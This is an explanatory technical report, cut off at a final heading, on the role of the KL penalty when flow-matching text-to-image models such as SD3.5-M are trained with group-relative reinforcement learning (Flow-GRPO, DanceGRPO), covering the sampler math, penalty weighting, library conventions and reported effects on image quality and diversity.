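# Keeping or dropping the KL penalty when flow-matching image generators are trained with group-relative reinforcement learning

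## How does group-relative reinforcement learning train a flow-matching image generator?

Many recent text-to-image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and FLUX, use flow matching, in which a neural network turns random noise into an image in a series of small steps. Pretraining on captioned pictures teaches the model to draw many kinds of images, but it remains unreliable at some tasks, such as drawing four clocks when the prompt asks for four or spelling the words on a sign. Since 2025, developers have often added a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model draws several images for one prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and training shifts the model towards the ones that scored better than the rest.

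The scorer only approximates what people want, so training can produce images that score well but look bad. One safeguard is the KL term, or KL penalty, which is added to the training objective to penalize the model for differing from a frozen copy of itself from the start of training. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

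Two methods of this kind, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), appeared within days of each other in May 2025. Flow-GRPO's objective includes a KL term, which DanceGRPO omits by default. By early 2026, Liu, He and Li (2026) had counted more than 200 papers in the line of research around Flow-GRPO in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*.

### Flow matching

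Take a training image x_0 (in practice a compressed encoding of one) and an array of Gaussian noise x_1 of the same size. Flow matching mixes them in proportions set by a time t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

The mixture x_t is the clean image x_0 at t = 0 and pure noise x_1 at t = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line with constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network, v_θ, takes x_t, the time t and the prompt c, and predicts that velocity. Pretraining minimises the squared error of the prediction over many images, noise draws and times. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced a given mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average velocity over those pairs.

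Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step of size h against the predicted velocity, until t reaches 0:

x_next = x_t − h·v_θ(x_t, t, c)

A flow-matching generator makes an image by numerically solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Only the starting noise is random, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image.

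### Why training needs a random sampler

The reinforcement learning methods in this report are policy-gradient methods. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The training algorithm samples actions from the policy, measures their outcomes, and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to good outcomes more probable. For this to work, the actions must vary and their probabilities must be computable.

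*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) had already met both needs for diffusion models, which are related to flow-matching models and preceded them. The exact probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is impractical to compute, so the paper treats generation as a chain of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image; the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image; and a reward arrives only when the image is complete. Standard diffusion samplers draw each next image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network computes, so the probability density of each step can be calculated exactly and with little compute.

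A deterministic flow-matching sampler has no such Gaussian. From a given x_t it can reach only one next point, which leaves nothing to explore along the way and no usable step probability to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues solved this by switching, for training, to a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds noise at each step. With v short for the network's prediction, one step is

x_next = x_t − h·[v + (σ_t² / 2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v)] + σ_t·√h·z

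Here z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, and σ_t is a schedule, chosen by the experimenter, that sets how much of it is added. The expression x_t + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the original noise x_1. Each step therefore removes somewhat more of the estimated noise than the deterministic sampler would and replaces it with new noise. With the correction at this size, the partly denoised images at any time t have the same overall distribution as they would under the deterministic sampler.

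That guarantee holds for infinitely small steps, but real samplers take a few large ones. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that this sampler produces noisy images, which degrades the reward scores because reward models are trained on clean images. Xue and colleagues use a stochastic sampler of the same general form in DanceGRPO, but return to deterministic sampling when they evaluate the trained model.

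Each step now has a probability density, π_θ(x_next | x_t, c), which is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the network and whose variance is σ_t²·h. The trainer can compute this density under any copy of the model, even for a step that another copy took.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of images with the stochastic sampler, and the trainer stores every intermediate point. The README of the Flow-GRPO code, *Flow-GRPO* (2025), recommends 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 images per round. To reduce computation, Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps per image during training and 40 when they test the model.

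Implementations differ on whether the images in a group share the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues share it because different starting noises led to reward hacking and unstable training in their video experiments. The variation within a group then comes entirely from the noise that the sampler adds. The Flow-GRPO code offers shared starting noise as an option.

The scorer then rates each finished image, and this score is the reward. The score alone is a poor training signal, because 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, a critic, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first developed for language models, drops the critic and compares each image with the others in its group, which are generated from the same prompt. An image's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's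 mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group of four images earns rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
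| C | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Training will make the steps that led to C and D more probable and the steps that led to A and B less probable, with the highest- and lowest-scoring images having about three times as much influence as the middle two. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39, which changes only the scale.) Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the reward differences were. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four advantages, so trivial differences in reward can affect the model as much as important ones.

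Every step in generating an image receives that image's advantage. This is crude because, as Savani and colleagues point out, a high final score reinforces both an early step that introduced a wrong colour and the later step that corrected it.

### The update

The trainer now adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, which is the complete Flow-GRPO objective:

J(θ) = average over prompts, images i = 1…G and steps t = 1…T of { min[ρ_i,t·A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) }

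The symbols are these:

- θ stands for the weights of the model in training, and π_θ for that model's step probabilities.
- G is the number of images in a group and T the number of denoising steps in the update.
- A_i is the advantage of image i.
- ρ_i,t is the probability ratio for step t of image i: the density of that step under π_θ, divided by its density under π_old.
- π_old is the old policy, the recent copy of the model that generated the current batch of images.
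- ε is the clipping range, and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest end of it.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally the base model as it stood before reinforcement learning.
- KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the divergence between the next-step distributions of those two models from the same x_t, which for these Gaussians comes down to a scaled squared distance between their centres.
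- β is the coefficient that sets the strength of the KL term.

Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty and leaves the objective that DanceGRPO uses. The *Flow-GRPO* documentation for verl-omni, a training library that implements the method, lists the KL loss as an option with its own coefficient. The Flow-GRPO README advises anyone adapting the code to a new model to start with β = 0 and check whether the reward rises at all.

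*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping and suggested ε = 0.2 for general reinforcement learning problems. Image D has an advantage of 1.34, so each step on its path contributes 1.34 to the average at the start, when the step's ratio is 1. As a step becomes more probable, its contribution rises to 1.61 at a ratio of 1.2. Above that ratio the contribution stays at 1.61, so making the step more probable no longer raises the objective. For image A, the contribution is constant below a ratio of 0.8 instead.

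The minimum in the formula lets training correct updates that moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a step of image A has become 1.5 times as probable, the clipped product is −1.61 and the unclipped one is −2.01. The minimum selects −2.01, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the objective's incentive to push the ratio outside the clipping range, but does not limit the ratio or the KL divergence itself. All steps share the same weights, so an update driven by other images can move a step's ratio well past the range. Black and colleagues, like many others, describe clipping as a trust region, a zone that the model may not leave, which slightly overstates what clipping does.

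### The old policy and the reference model

π_old and π_ref are both copies of the model, and both restrain it, but the trainer replaces them at different times. At the start of each round, the trainer copies the current weights into the old policy, π_old, and generates new images with it. The reference model, π_ref, normally stays as it was when training began.

Clipping therefore limits how much the policy changes in each round, while the KL term penalizes its total distance from the reference model. Suppose a step becomes 1% more probable in every round. Its ratio to the old policy never exceeds 1.01, so clipping with a range of 0.2 never takes effect. After 100 rounds, however, the step is 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the KL term penalizes that accumulated change.

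The effect of clipping also depends on the number of weight updates per round. During the first update, the model and the old policy are identical, so every ratio equals 1. (The ratio still carries a training signal because the trainer treats the denominator as a fixed number and differentiates only the numerator, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains.) Clipping can take effect only from the second update onwards. The Flow-GRPO README's recommended settings give two updates per round, as does verl-omni's worked example, which splits 512 images (16 for each of 32 prompts) into two batches of 256. If a trainer makes only one update per round, which Savani and colleagues describe as common when generating images takes little compute, clipping does nothing, and the KL term is the only one of the two restraints that has an effect.

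The literature does not always distinguish the old policy from the reference model reliably. The survey by Liu, He and Li puts the reference model in the denominator of the probability ratio, where Flow-GRPO has the old policy. "KL penalty" also has an earlier meaning, a penalty on divergence from the old policy, which Schulman and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best version of their penalty 0.74, and training with neither −0.39. These results are a reason to restrain each update, but they are not evidence for or against a penalty on distance from a frozen reference model.

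### Rewards, and what can go wrong with them

Training maximises an automatic score, called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want from the image. Flow-GRPO's experiments use three such rewards.

The GenEval reward is a rule-based score for whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear in the image. It builds on the *GenEval* benchmark (Ghosh, 2023), which checks images with object detectors and agrees well with human judges. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories, from single objects to attribute binding (giving the right colour to the right object). Liu and colleagues award partial credit, so an image with three clocks earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The OCR reward uses optical character recognition to read the text in the image, then scores its match to the requested text by how many single-character edits separate them. PickScore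 is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of images, and it gives a general preference score for an image and its prompt.

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while image quality, diversity or another property that the reward does not cover gets worse. For example, when Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1, a model of human preference, its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372 but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. They describe the resulting images as unnatural and "oily". Adding a second reward for the match between text and image instead raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.687. A narrow reward does not always do this damage. The same HPS-v2.1 training raised the GenEval score of the older Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.421 to 0.521.

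Diversity collapse means that different random seeds give nearly the same image for a prompt. Nothing in the group-relative advantage prevents this, because the advantage depends only on reward scores. A model that produced the same excellent image for a prompt with every seed would earn as much reward as a model that produced a hundred different, equally good ones.

To detect reward hacking, researchers track held-out metrics, which are quality or preference scores that play no part in training. These too are learned models with blind spots of their own, and some resemble the rewards closely: a model trained on PickScore may well gain on another preference score for the same superficial reasons. Four recur in the experiments on the KL term:

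- Aesthetic is a simple predictor of visual appeal, which its makers fitted to 176,000 human ratings. It never sees the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so a handsome picture of the wrong thing can score highly.
- DeQA uses a multimodal language model to judge technical quality, including distortions and damaged texture.
- ImageReward is a human-preference model that covers the match with the prompt, visual fidelity and safety.
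- HPSv3 is a later version of the Human Preference Score that Xue and colleagues trained on; it is absent from the original Flow-GRPO evaluation, and later papers use it.

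## What does the KL term do to a training update?

At each denoising step, the KL term compares the velocities that the model in training and the reference model predict for the same partly denoised image. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared difference between them, regardless of the image's reward score. The penalty also depends on the time t, because the sampler adds a different amount of noise at each step.

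### The penalty for one step

The noise schedule fixes the variance of a step at σ_t²·h for both models, so from a given x_t their next-step Gaussians differ only in their means, μ_θ and μ_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ − log π_ref over draws x from π_θ. For two Gaussians of equal variance the normalising constants cancel, which leaves

KL = average of [‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖²] / (2σ_t²·h)

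The draws scatter around μ_θ, and that scatter adds the same amount to both squared distances. Only the gap between the means survives:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²·h)

The penalty measures how far the mean has moved relative to the sampler's noise. The KL is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 2 for a shift of two.

To express this in velocities, take the sampler's step from the previous section and collect the terms that contain v. The terms in x_t are identical for both models and cancel:

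μ_θ − μ_ref = −h·[1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t)]·(v_θ − v_ref)

Putting this into the KL gives the closed form that Liu and colleagues use in Flow-GRPO:

KL = (h/2)·[1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

*APEX* (2026), which presents a method for balancing several rewards on SD3.5-M, follows the same derivation and sums the step values to get the KL for a whole path from noise to image. One prediction from each model gives the exact value for a step, so the trainer does not have to estimate it from extra samples.

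### Late steps cost more than early ones

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule is σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. Under this schedule both terms in the square bracket contain the same factor √((1 − t)/t), and the weight on the squared velocity difference simplifies to

w(t) = (h/2)·(a/2 + 1/a)²·(1 − t)/t

With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps (h = 0.1), this weight is 0.158·(1 − t)/t. The last column of the table gives the weight for a sampler with a constant noise level of 0.7.

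| Time t | Standard deviation of the step's noise, σ_t·√h | Weight w(t), Flow-GRPO schedule | Weight with constant σ_t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early, mostly noise) | 0.664 | 0.018 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 (late, nearly clean) | 0.074 | 1.42 | 1.05 |

The same change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the KL penalty at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. It moves the mean by the same distance at both steps, because the bracket in the formula for μ_θ − μ_ref equals 1 + a²/2, or 1.245, at every t. But the later step, t = 0.1, has a ninth of the noise, and the KL divides by the noise squared. If the velocity changed equally at t = 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, the step at 0.1 would account for 47% of the total penalty.

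The noise schedule causes most of this tilt. With constant noise, the ratio between the late and early weights falls from 81 to about 10. Lowering the overall noise level by halving a to 0.35 makes the penalty for a given velocity change 2.9 times as large, because the same shift is larger relative to the noise. β therefore needs retuning when the sampler changes.

Judging from the formula, the KL term may protect fine detail better than variety of layout, because early steps mostly settle an image's layout and late steps its texture. However, the same velocity change also alters the log-probability of a sampled step nine times as much at the late step, so the reward's part of the gradient is larger there too, which weakens this inference. How the two balance depends on how strongly the noise at each step affects the final score, which the formula does not determine. A designer who wanted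 to protect layout could change the weights to constrain early steps more strongly.

### What the released code computes

The public training library verl-omni (2026) adapts its sampler and clipped loss from the original Flow-GRPO scripts. Its KL loss takes the squared difference between the two means, averages it over all the numbers in the image's encoding (its latent), and divides by 2σ_t². The closed form instead sums over the latent and includes the step size h in the variance, so verl-omni's loss equals the exact KL multiplied by h and divided by the number of latent values.

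With equal steps, neither change affects the ratio of 81. With unequal steps, the weight grows with h² instead of h, so doubling a step's length quadruples the penalty for the same velocity change, whereas the exact KL would double it.

The logged values, however, are far from the formula's. SD3.5-M encodes a 512 × 512 image as 65,536 numbers. Suppose the trained model's velocity differs from the reference model's by 0.01 in each. At t = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the exact KL is 1.04, but the library logs 0.0000016. Readers can compare KL curves from different codebases only if they know which of these conventions each codebase follows.

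The averaging does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward. The sampler file, verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), averages the log-probabilities over the latent in the same way, so the factor of 65,536 shrinks both the reward term and the penalty, and it cancels while the probability ratios are close to 1. The missing h does not cancel, because the log-probabilities include it. At h = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.04 in the library's settings acts like β = 0.004 in the formula. The library also offers DanceGRPO's sampler, for which the stored noise figure already includes √h. With that sampler, a coefficient of 0.04 acts like β = 0.04, which makes the penalty ten times as strong.

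At the first step, t = 1, the schedule makes σ_t infinite and the closed-form weight is zero. The sampler code keeps σ_t finite by using the next time on the grid in the denominator, which gives that step a small weight of about 0.010 with ten equal steps.

Some penalties called "KL" don't have this weighting. The same verl-omni file implements DiffusionNFT, which trains on noised copies of finished images. Its reference penalty is the plain mean squared difference between the two velocity predictions, so a velocity change of a given size is penalized equally at every t.

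### A pull that starts at zero

When training begins, the model is identical to the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero. Its gradient, which for a given step is proportional to β·w(t)·(v_θ − v_ref), is also zero, and the first update is the same one that training without the penalty would make from the same images. As the model drifts from the reference, the penalty grows with the square of the velocity difference, and the pull back towards the reference grows in proportion to that difference.

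A one-dimensional example shows where the drift settles. Let d be the size of the drift, and suppose each unit of drift raises the reward part of the objective by g. Subtracting the KL penalty gives a total of g·d − β·w·d², which is largest at d = g/(2βw), so halving β doubles the drift. If the reward is flat in some direction, g is zero and the best drift is zero for any positive β. Noisy gradients or changes to shared weights can still cause drift in that direction, and KL-free training has nothing to reverse it. This may be why a weak penalty can preserve properties that the reward doesn't measure while barely slowing gains in those it does, though a real network cannot move in each direction independently.

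The KL term's effect depends on measuring distance from a fixed model. The full objective in *APEX* has the old policy in the KL term, although the accompanying text specifies the reference policy. As printed, the objective would reset the penalty to zero at the start of every round. A KL limit relative to the old policy can still restrain each update, and the objective on the *Flow DPPO Project Page* combines such a limit with a separate penalty relative to the reference model.

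### The distribution that β aims at

Suppose training could produce any distribution p over images for a prompt, and maximised the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the reference distribution. The best distribution would then be

p*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first part does not depend on p. The second is at its largest, zero, only when p equals p*. This is an exponential tilt of the reference distribution: each image keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward.

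If the reference model produces two images equally often and one scores 0.1 more than the other, the higher-scoring image is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other in the tilted distribution.

| β | Odds for the better image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| approaching 0 | winner takes all |

At β = 0.04, the optimal model produces the better image 92.4% of the time. Producing it every time would raise the average reward by 0.0076 but increase the penalty by 0.0107.

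The formula favours images that the reference model was already likely to produce. At β = 0.04, an image that the reference model produces a hundred times less often than another needs a reward lead of 0.04 × ln 100, or about 0.18, to become equally common. A bizarre image therefore needs a large reward advantage to displace plausible ones.

The KL term matters most for diversity when images earn the same reward. Any positive β keeps their relative frequency exactly as it was in the reference model, whereas with β = 0 every mixture of top-scoring images is equally good. The term does not reward variety itself, so if the reference model already draws nearly the same picture each time for a prompt, the penalty helps to keep it that way.

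### Why the odds are only a guide

The formula weighs β against the raw reward, but Flow-GRPO normally standardises rewards first. In verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.workers.utils.losses* (2026), the total loss is the clipped policy loss, which already contains the standardised advantages, plus the coefficient times the KL loss. The penalty never enters the reward that the trainer divides by a standard deviation. (For language models, as the *Flow-GRPO* documentation notes, trainers may instead build the penalty into the reward.)

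Dividing the reward by its standard deviation S has the same effect on the balance between reward and KL penalty as multiplying β by S. In the example of two equally common images whose rewards differ by 0.1, S is 0.05. A β of 0.04 then has the same effect as a β of 0.002 with the raw reward, and the predicted odds rise from 12:1 to e⁵⁰:1. A reward difference of 0.001 would give the same advantages, and so the same odds.

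Standardisation also weakens the KL penalty as training succeeds. As a group's rewards become more uniform, standardisation magnifies the remaining differences, while the KL coefficient stays the same. Once the better image appears 92.4% of the time, S has fallen to about 0.027, and the nominal coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.0011.

The KL penalty's effective strength depends on which standard deviation the trainer uses to scale the advantages. By default, verl-omni's advantage function divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which includes differences between easy and hard prompts. If that standard deviation were 0.3, the nominal β of 0.04 would act like 0.012 for every prompt in the batch. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation instead gives every prompt a different effective β, and the penalty is weakest where the images score most alike. A third setting skips the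 division, so β is again measured directly against the raw reward. Two papers that report the same β may therefore have used penalties of different strength.

The library omits the step size, which reduces the effective coefficient again. With h = 0.1 and S = 0.05, a configured coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.0002 in the ideal formula. At that value, the formula predicts that the highest-reward images will take nearly all the probability whenever rewards differ noticeably. Real runs stop long before reaching that optimum. The network also cannot represent every distribution, and training does not change the distribution of the starting noise, so even in theory the tilt applies separately to the images reachable from each starting noise. In practice, β is better understood as controlling how strongly the penalty pulls the model back toward the reference than as setting the final odds, and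 researchers have to find a suitable value by experiment.

### The computing cost

The KL term requires the reference model's prediction as well as the current model's at every denoising step used for training. This takes one extra forward pass per step but no backward pass, because the reference model is not updated. With the Flow-GRPO README's 1,152 images per round and ten steps per image, the reference model makes 11,520 extra predictions per round.

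A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, generating a step takes one unit and training on it takes about three, so the reference pass raises the total from four units to five, or by about 25%. Total time rises by a smaller percentage because the scorer also takes time. The increase is also smaller if the trainer trains on only some of the steps. The OCR example in the *Flow-GRPO* documentation trains on two steps per image, so if generation takes ten steps, the total rises from roughly 16 units to 18, or by 12.5%.

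Keeping a reference model for the KL term need not take much extra memory. Many trainers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices (adapters). Switching the adapters off recovers the reference model, so it doesn't need a second copy of the weights. Training all the weights does require a separate frozen copy, which takes about 5 gigabytes for SD3.5-M's roughly 2.5 billion parameters at two bytes each.

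In verl-omni, the switch that enables the KL loss is separate from its coefficient. If a developer leaves the switch on and sets the coefficient to zero, the KL term doesn't affect the updates, but training still has to run the reference passes and keeps recording how far the model has drifted.

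## What happened when Flow-GRPO was trained with and without the term?

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on each of Flow-GRPO's three rewards, with and without the KL term. Under the two rule-based rewards, GenEval and OCR, both versions learned the task about equally well, but image quality fell a lot without the KL term. Under PickScore, the quality scores barely differed, but the model trained without the term drew nearly the same image for a given prompt from every random seed.

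### How the comparison worked

Every run used groups of 24 images at 512 × 512 pixels and trained LoRA adapters on 24 A800 GPUs. Liu and colleagues kept all training settings except β the same across the three tasks. In the runs with the KL term, β was 0.04 for GenEval and OCR and 0.01 for PickScore. Another version of the paper lists values ten times smaller, 0.004 and 0.001. Both pairs may describe the same penalty under different conventions, since verl-omni leaves the step size out of its KL, and that step size is 0.1 with ten equal steps.

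Even the base model produces drifting colours and blurred detail when it is sampled stochastically in ten steps, as in training. At the 40 steps used in testing, however, Liu and colleagues could see no difference between stochastic and deterministic samples. Poor images at test time therefore come from a change in the model, not from too few sampling steps.

Liu and colleagues measured each reward on that task's test prompts. For the held-out metrics, they used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts Google researchers wrote to test many different abilities of image generators. The metrics included Aesthetic, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a multimodal model that scores images for human preference. A drop on DrawBench means the damage has spread beyond the kind of prompt the model was trained on.

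### Equal task scores, unequal images

The table gives the main results for the two rule-based rewards. DeQA runs from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | Measure | Base model | Without KL | With KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GenEval | DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| GenEval | ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| OCR | OCR score | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
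| OCR | DeQA | 4.07 | 3.66 | 4.06 |

GenEval training lowered the model's DeQA score by 1.30 points without the KL term and by 0.06 with it. ImageReward fell by 0.43 without the term and rose by 0.16 with it. The rise makes sense because ImageReward partly measures how well an image matches its prompt, which should improve once a model has learned to count and place objects. The model trained without the term also learned those skills, as its GenEval score shows, so it must have lost enough visual quality, or enough of the other abilities that DrawBench tests, to outweigh the gain.

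The OCR runs followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. DeQA fell by 0.41 without the penalty and by 0.01 with it. The model trained without the penalty scored 0.01 higher on the task itself, a difference too small to mean much.

A rule-based scorer gives full marks to any image that satisfies the rule. Four clocks on a smeared grey wall earn the same GenEval reward as four clocks in a detailed shop window, so a model can shift from producing the second image to producing the first without losing reward. The shift may even increase the reward if an object detector finds the clocks more easily against a plain background.

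Later work on KL-free Flow-GRPO models fits this account. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, show Flow-GRPO images that lost detail, variety and agreement with the prompt as the proxy reward rose. The supplement to the conference version, *GRPO-Guard* (2026), examines the damage during denoising by converting the model's prediction at each step into an estimate of the finished image. At the early, noisy steps, the estimates contained little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, in simple and uniform surroundings. At the last steps, the model left noise and artefacts in the picture instead of refining fine detail as the base model does.

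The same supplement also describes a test in which human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on each of the GenEval and OCR tasks. They clearly preferred models trained with GRPO-Guard's modified clipping to the unmodified baselines, both for image quality and overall. None of the models used a KL term, so the result supports the view that the baselines lost quality but doesn't show whether a KL term would have prevented it.

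### Under PickScore, variety suffers instead

PickScore rewards attractive images, so training on it helps keep them attractive. Quality scores barely differed between the versions trained with and without the KL term. Dropping the term therefore doesn't always make images look worse, although people often read the Flow-GRPO results that way. What gets worse depends on what the reward leaves out, which in PickScore's case is variety.

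The quality scores agree partly because PickScore overlaps with the other preference models, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. DeQA is a better check because it measures technical quality rather than preference, and it also showed little difference. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement calls reward hacking under PickScore "relatively minor", and its experiments use a looser clipping range for that reward. Xue and colleagues, who trained DanceGRPO largely on preference scores, also saw less need for the penalty.

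None of these metrics could have detected the loss of diversity that Liu and colleagues describe, because each one, like the reward, scores images one at a time. Detecting that loss requires comparing images generated from the same prompt, for example by measuring the average distance between their features in an image-recognition network.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the collapse but did not quantify it. Their pictures compare the base model with both trained versions on prompts such as "Lunch in Bavaria - oil painting". The pictures show a large effect, but not how many prompts collapsed or how much variety the version with the KL term lost relative to the base model. The *Flow-GRPO* code repository offers a trained model for each task, and later researchers have analysed these models more closely.

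A plausible reason PickScore reduces variety so much is that its scores almost never tie. Under the GenEval reward, a group in which every image is correct has no differences in reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not push the model in any direction. If each image independently had a 95% chance of full marks, this would happen in 29% of groups of 24. The proportion is probably higher, because failures cluster on hard prompts. With PickScore, standardisation magnifies the top image's lead even when all 24 images are good, so the model can keep narrowing towards the kind of image that scores highest for as long as training lasts.

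When every image in a GenEval group gets the same reward, the KL term is the only part of the objective with a gradient, and it pulls the model back towards the reference model. Under PickScore, the term penalises the model for concentrating probability on the highest-scoring images.

The difference between the rewards is not clear-cut, however. Liu and colleagues say, of all three tasks together, that removing the term harmed both quality and diversity in their sample images. The images from Wang, Liang and colleagues also show a loss of both. The ablation is evidence of a large loss of measured quality under the rule-based rewards and very little under PickScore, but it does not establish that images stay varied when a model is trained on GenEval or OCR without the KL term.

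### The penalty slows the early climb

Liu and colleagues plot the reward over about 5,000 training steps for GenEval, 1,200 for OCR and 3,000 for PickScore. In these curves, the KL term slows early training. Liu and colleagues report that with a suitable β, the run with the term eventually reaches the same high reward as the run without it and keeps its image quality. They say this requires longer training but don't give the number of extra steps.

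Comparing the two versions by training steps also understates how much computation the KL penalty requires. The reference passes can increase computation per step by up to 25%, so 5,000 steps with the penalty could take as much computation as 6,250 without it. A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of computation, which this experiment did not do.

The *GRPO-Guard* supplement reports a partial replication on the OCR task. Adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.04 to Flow-GRPO substantially slowed its progress, which the supplement calls consistent with earlier observations. The replication is not fully independent, since *GRPO-Guard* and *Flow-GRPO* share five authors. *GRPO-Guard* also gives a less favorable account of the final outcome than Liu and colleagues do, warning that the penalty can slow gains in true quality as well as in the proxy reward, and may leave the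 model worse overall.

### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is not "empirically equivalent to early stopping", because the version trained with it reached the same reward as the KL-free version and still produced good images. If the penalty only slowed training down, a developer could get the same benefit with less compute by training without it and stopping sooner.

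The GenEval results give this argument some support. Both runs finished with a reward of 0.95, but the DeQA score for image quality was 4.01 with the KL penalty and 2.77 without it. If the two runs had followed the same path at different speeds, models with equal rewards should look equally good.

But the model can keep changing long after the reward levels off. The published DeQA score describes the KL-free model after training, and the learning curves track only the reward, so neither shows what the KL-free images looked like when the reward first reached 0.95. If DeQA was still near 4 at that point, stopping there would have worked as well as the penalty and taken less time.

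A toy example shows how this could happen. Let a be a skill that the developer wants and b a side effect that the scorer slightly likes, such as emptier backgrounds. Both start at zero, and the reward is

R = −½(a − 1)² − 0.005(b − 1)²

The reward is highest when a and b both equal 1, but it depends a hundred times more strongly on a, the skill, than on b. Plain gradient training for a time τ gives a = 1 − e^(−τ) and b = 1 − e^(−0.01τ). The alternative is to subtract a penalty of 0.05(a² + b²) from the reward and train until a and b stop changing.

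| Training | Skill a | Side effect b |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped at τ = 2.4 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| No penalty, continued to τ = 100 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| With penalty, trained to the end | 0.909 | 0.091 |

Compared with the long run, the run with the penalty gives up a little skill and avoids most of the side effect, but it does slightly worse than a run stopped at the same level of skill. An experimenter who looked only at the last two rows would therefore overrate the penalty. A real network has noisy updates and far more directions to drift in, so the example doesn't predict which method would work better for SD3.5-M. It does show that comparing two finished models isn't enough to decide the question.

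Other evidence favours Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tracked the proxy reward alongside a "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, using PickScore as the gold score during training on the GenEval and OCR tasks. In their plot, the gold score for KL-free Flow-GRPO soon begins a continued fall while the proxy reward is still rising. A developer who stopped at the peak of the gold score would then have to give up some task performance, which is the risk described in the supplement, that early stopping can end training too soon. If the penalised run reaches the full reward without the same fall, using the penalty differs in practice from stopping early.

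Settling this would require saving checkpoints throughout both runs and plotting DeQA against GenEval score for each. If the penalised models had higher DeQA at every GenEval score, stopping the KL-free run early could not match them. If the two curves coincided until the reward levelled off, most of the penalty's benefit in the table would come from training the KL-free model for too long.

Early stopping has another weakness under PickScore, because a developer watching held-out quality scores would see almost no drop and would let the run continue while its images became more alike. The stopping rule would need to measure diversity, whereas the KL term restrains the model even if no one tracks this.

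### How far the results extend

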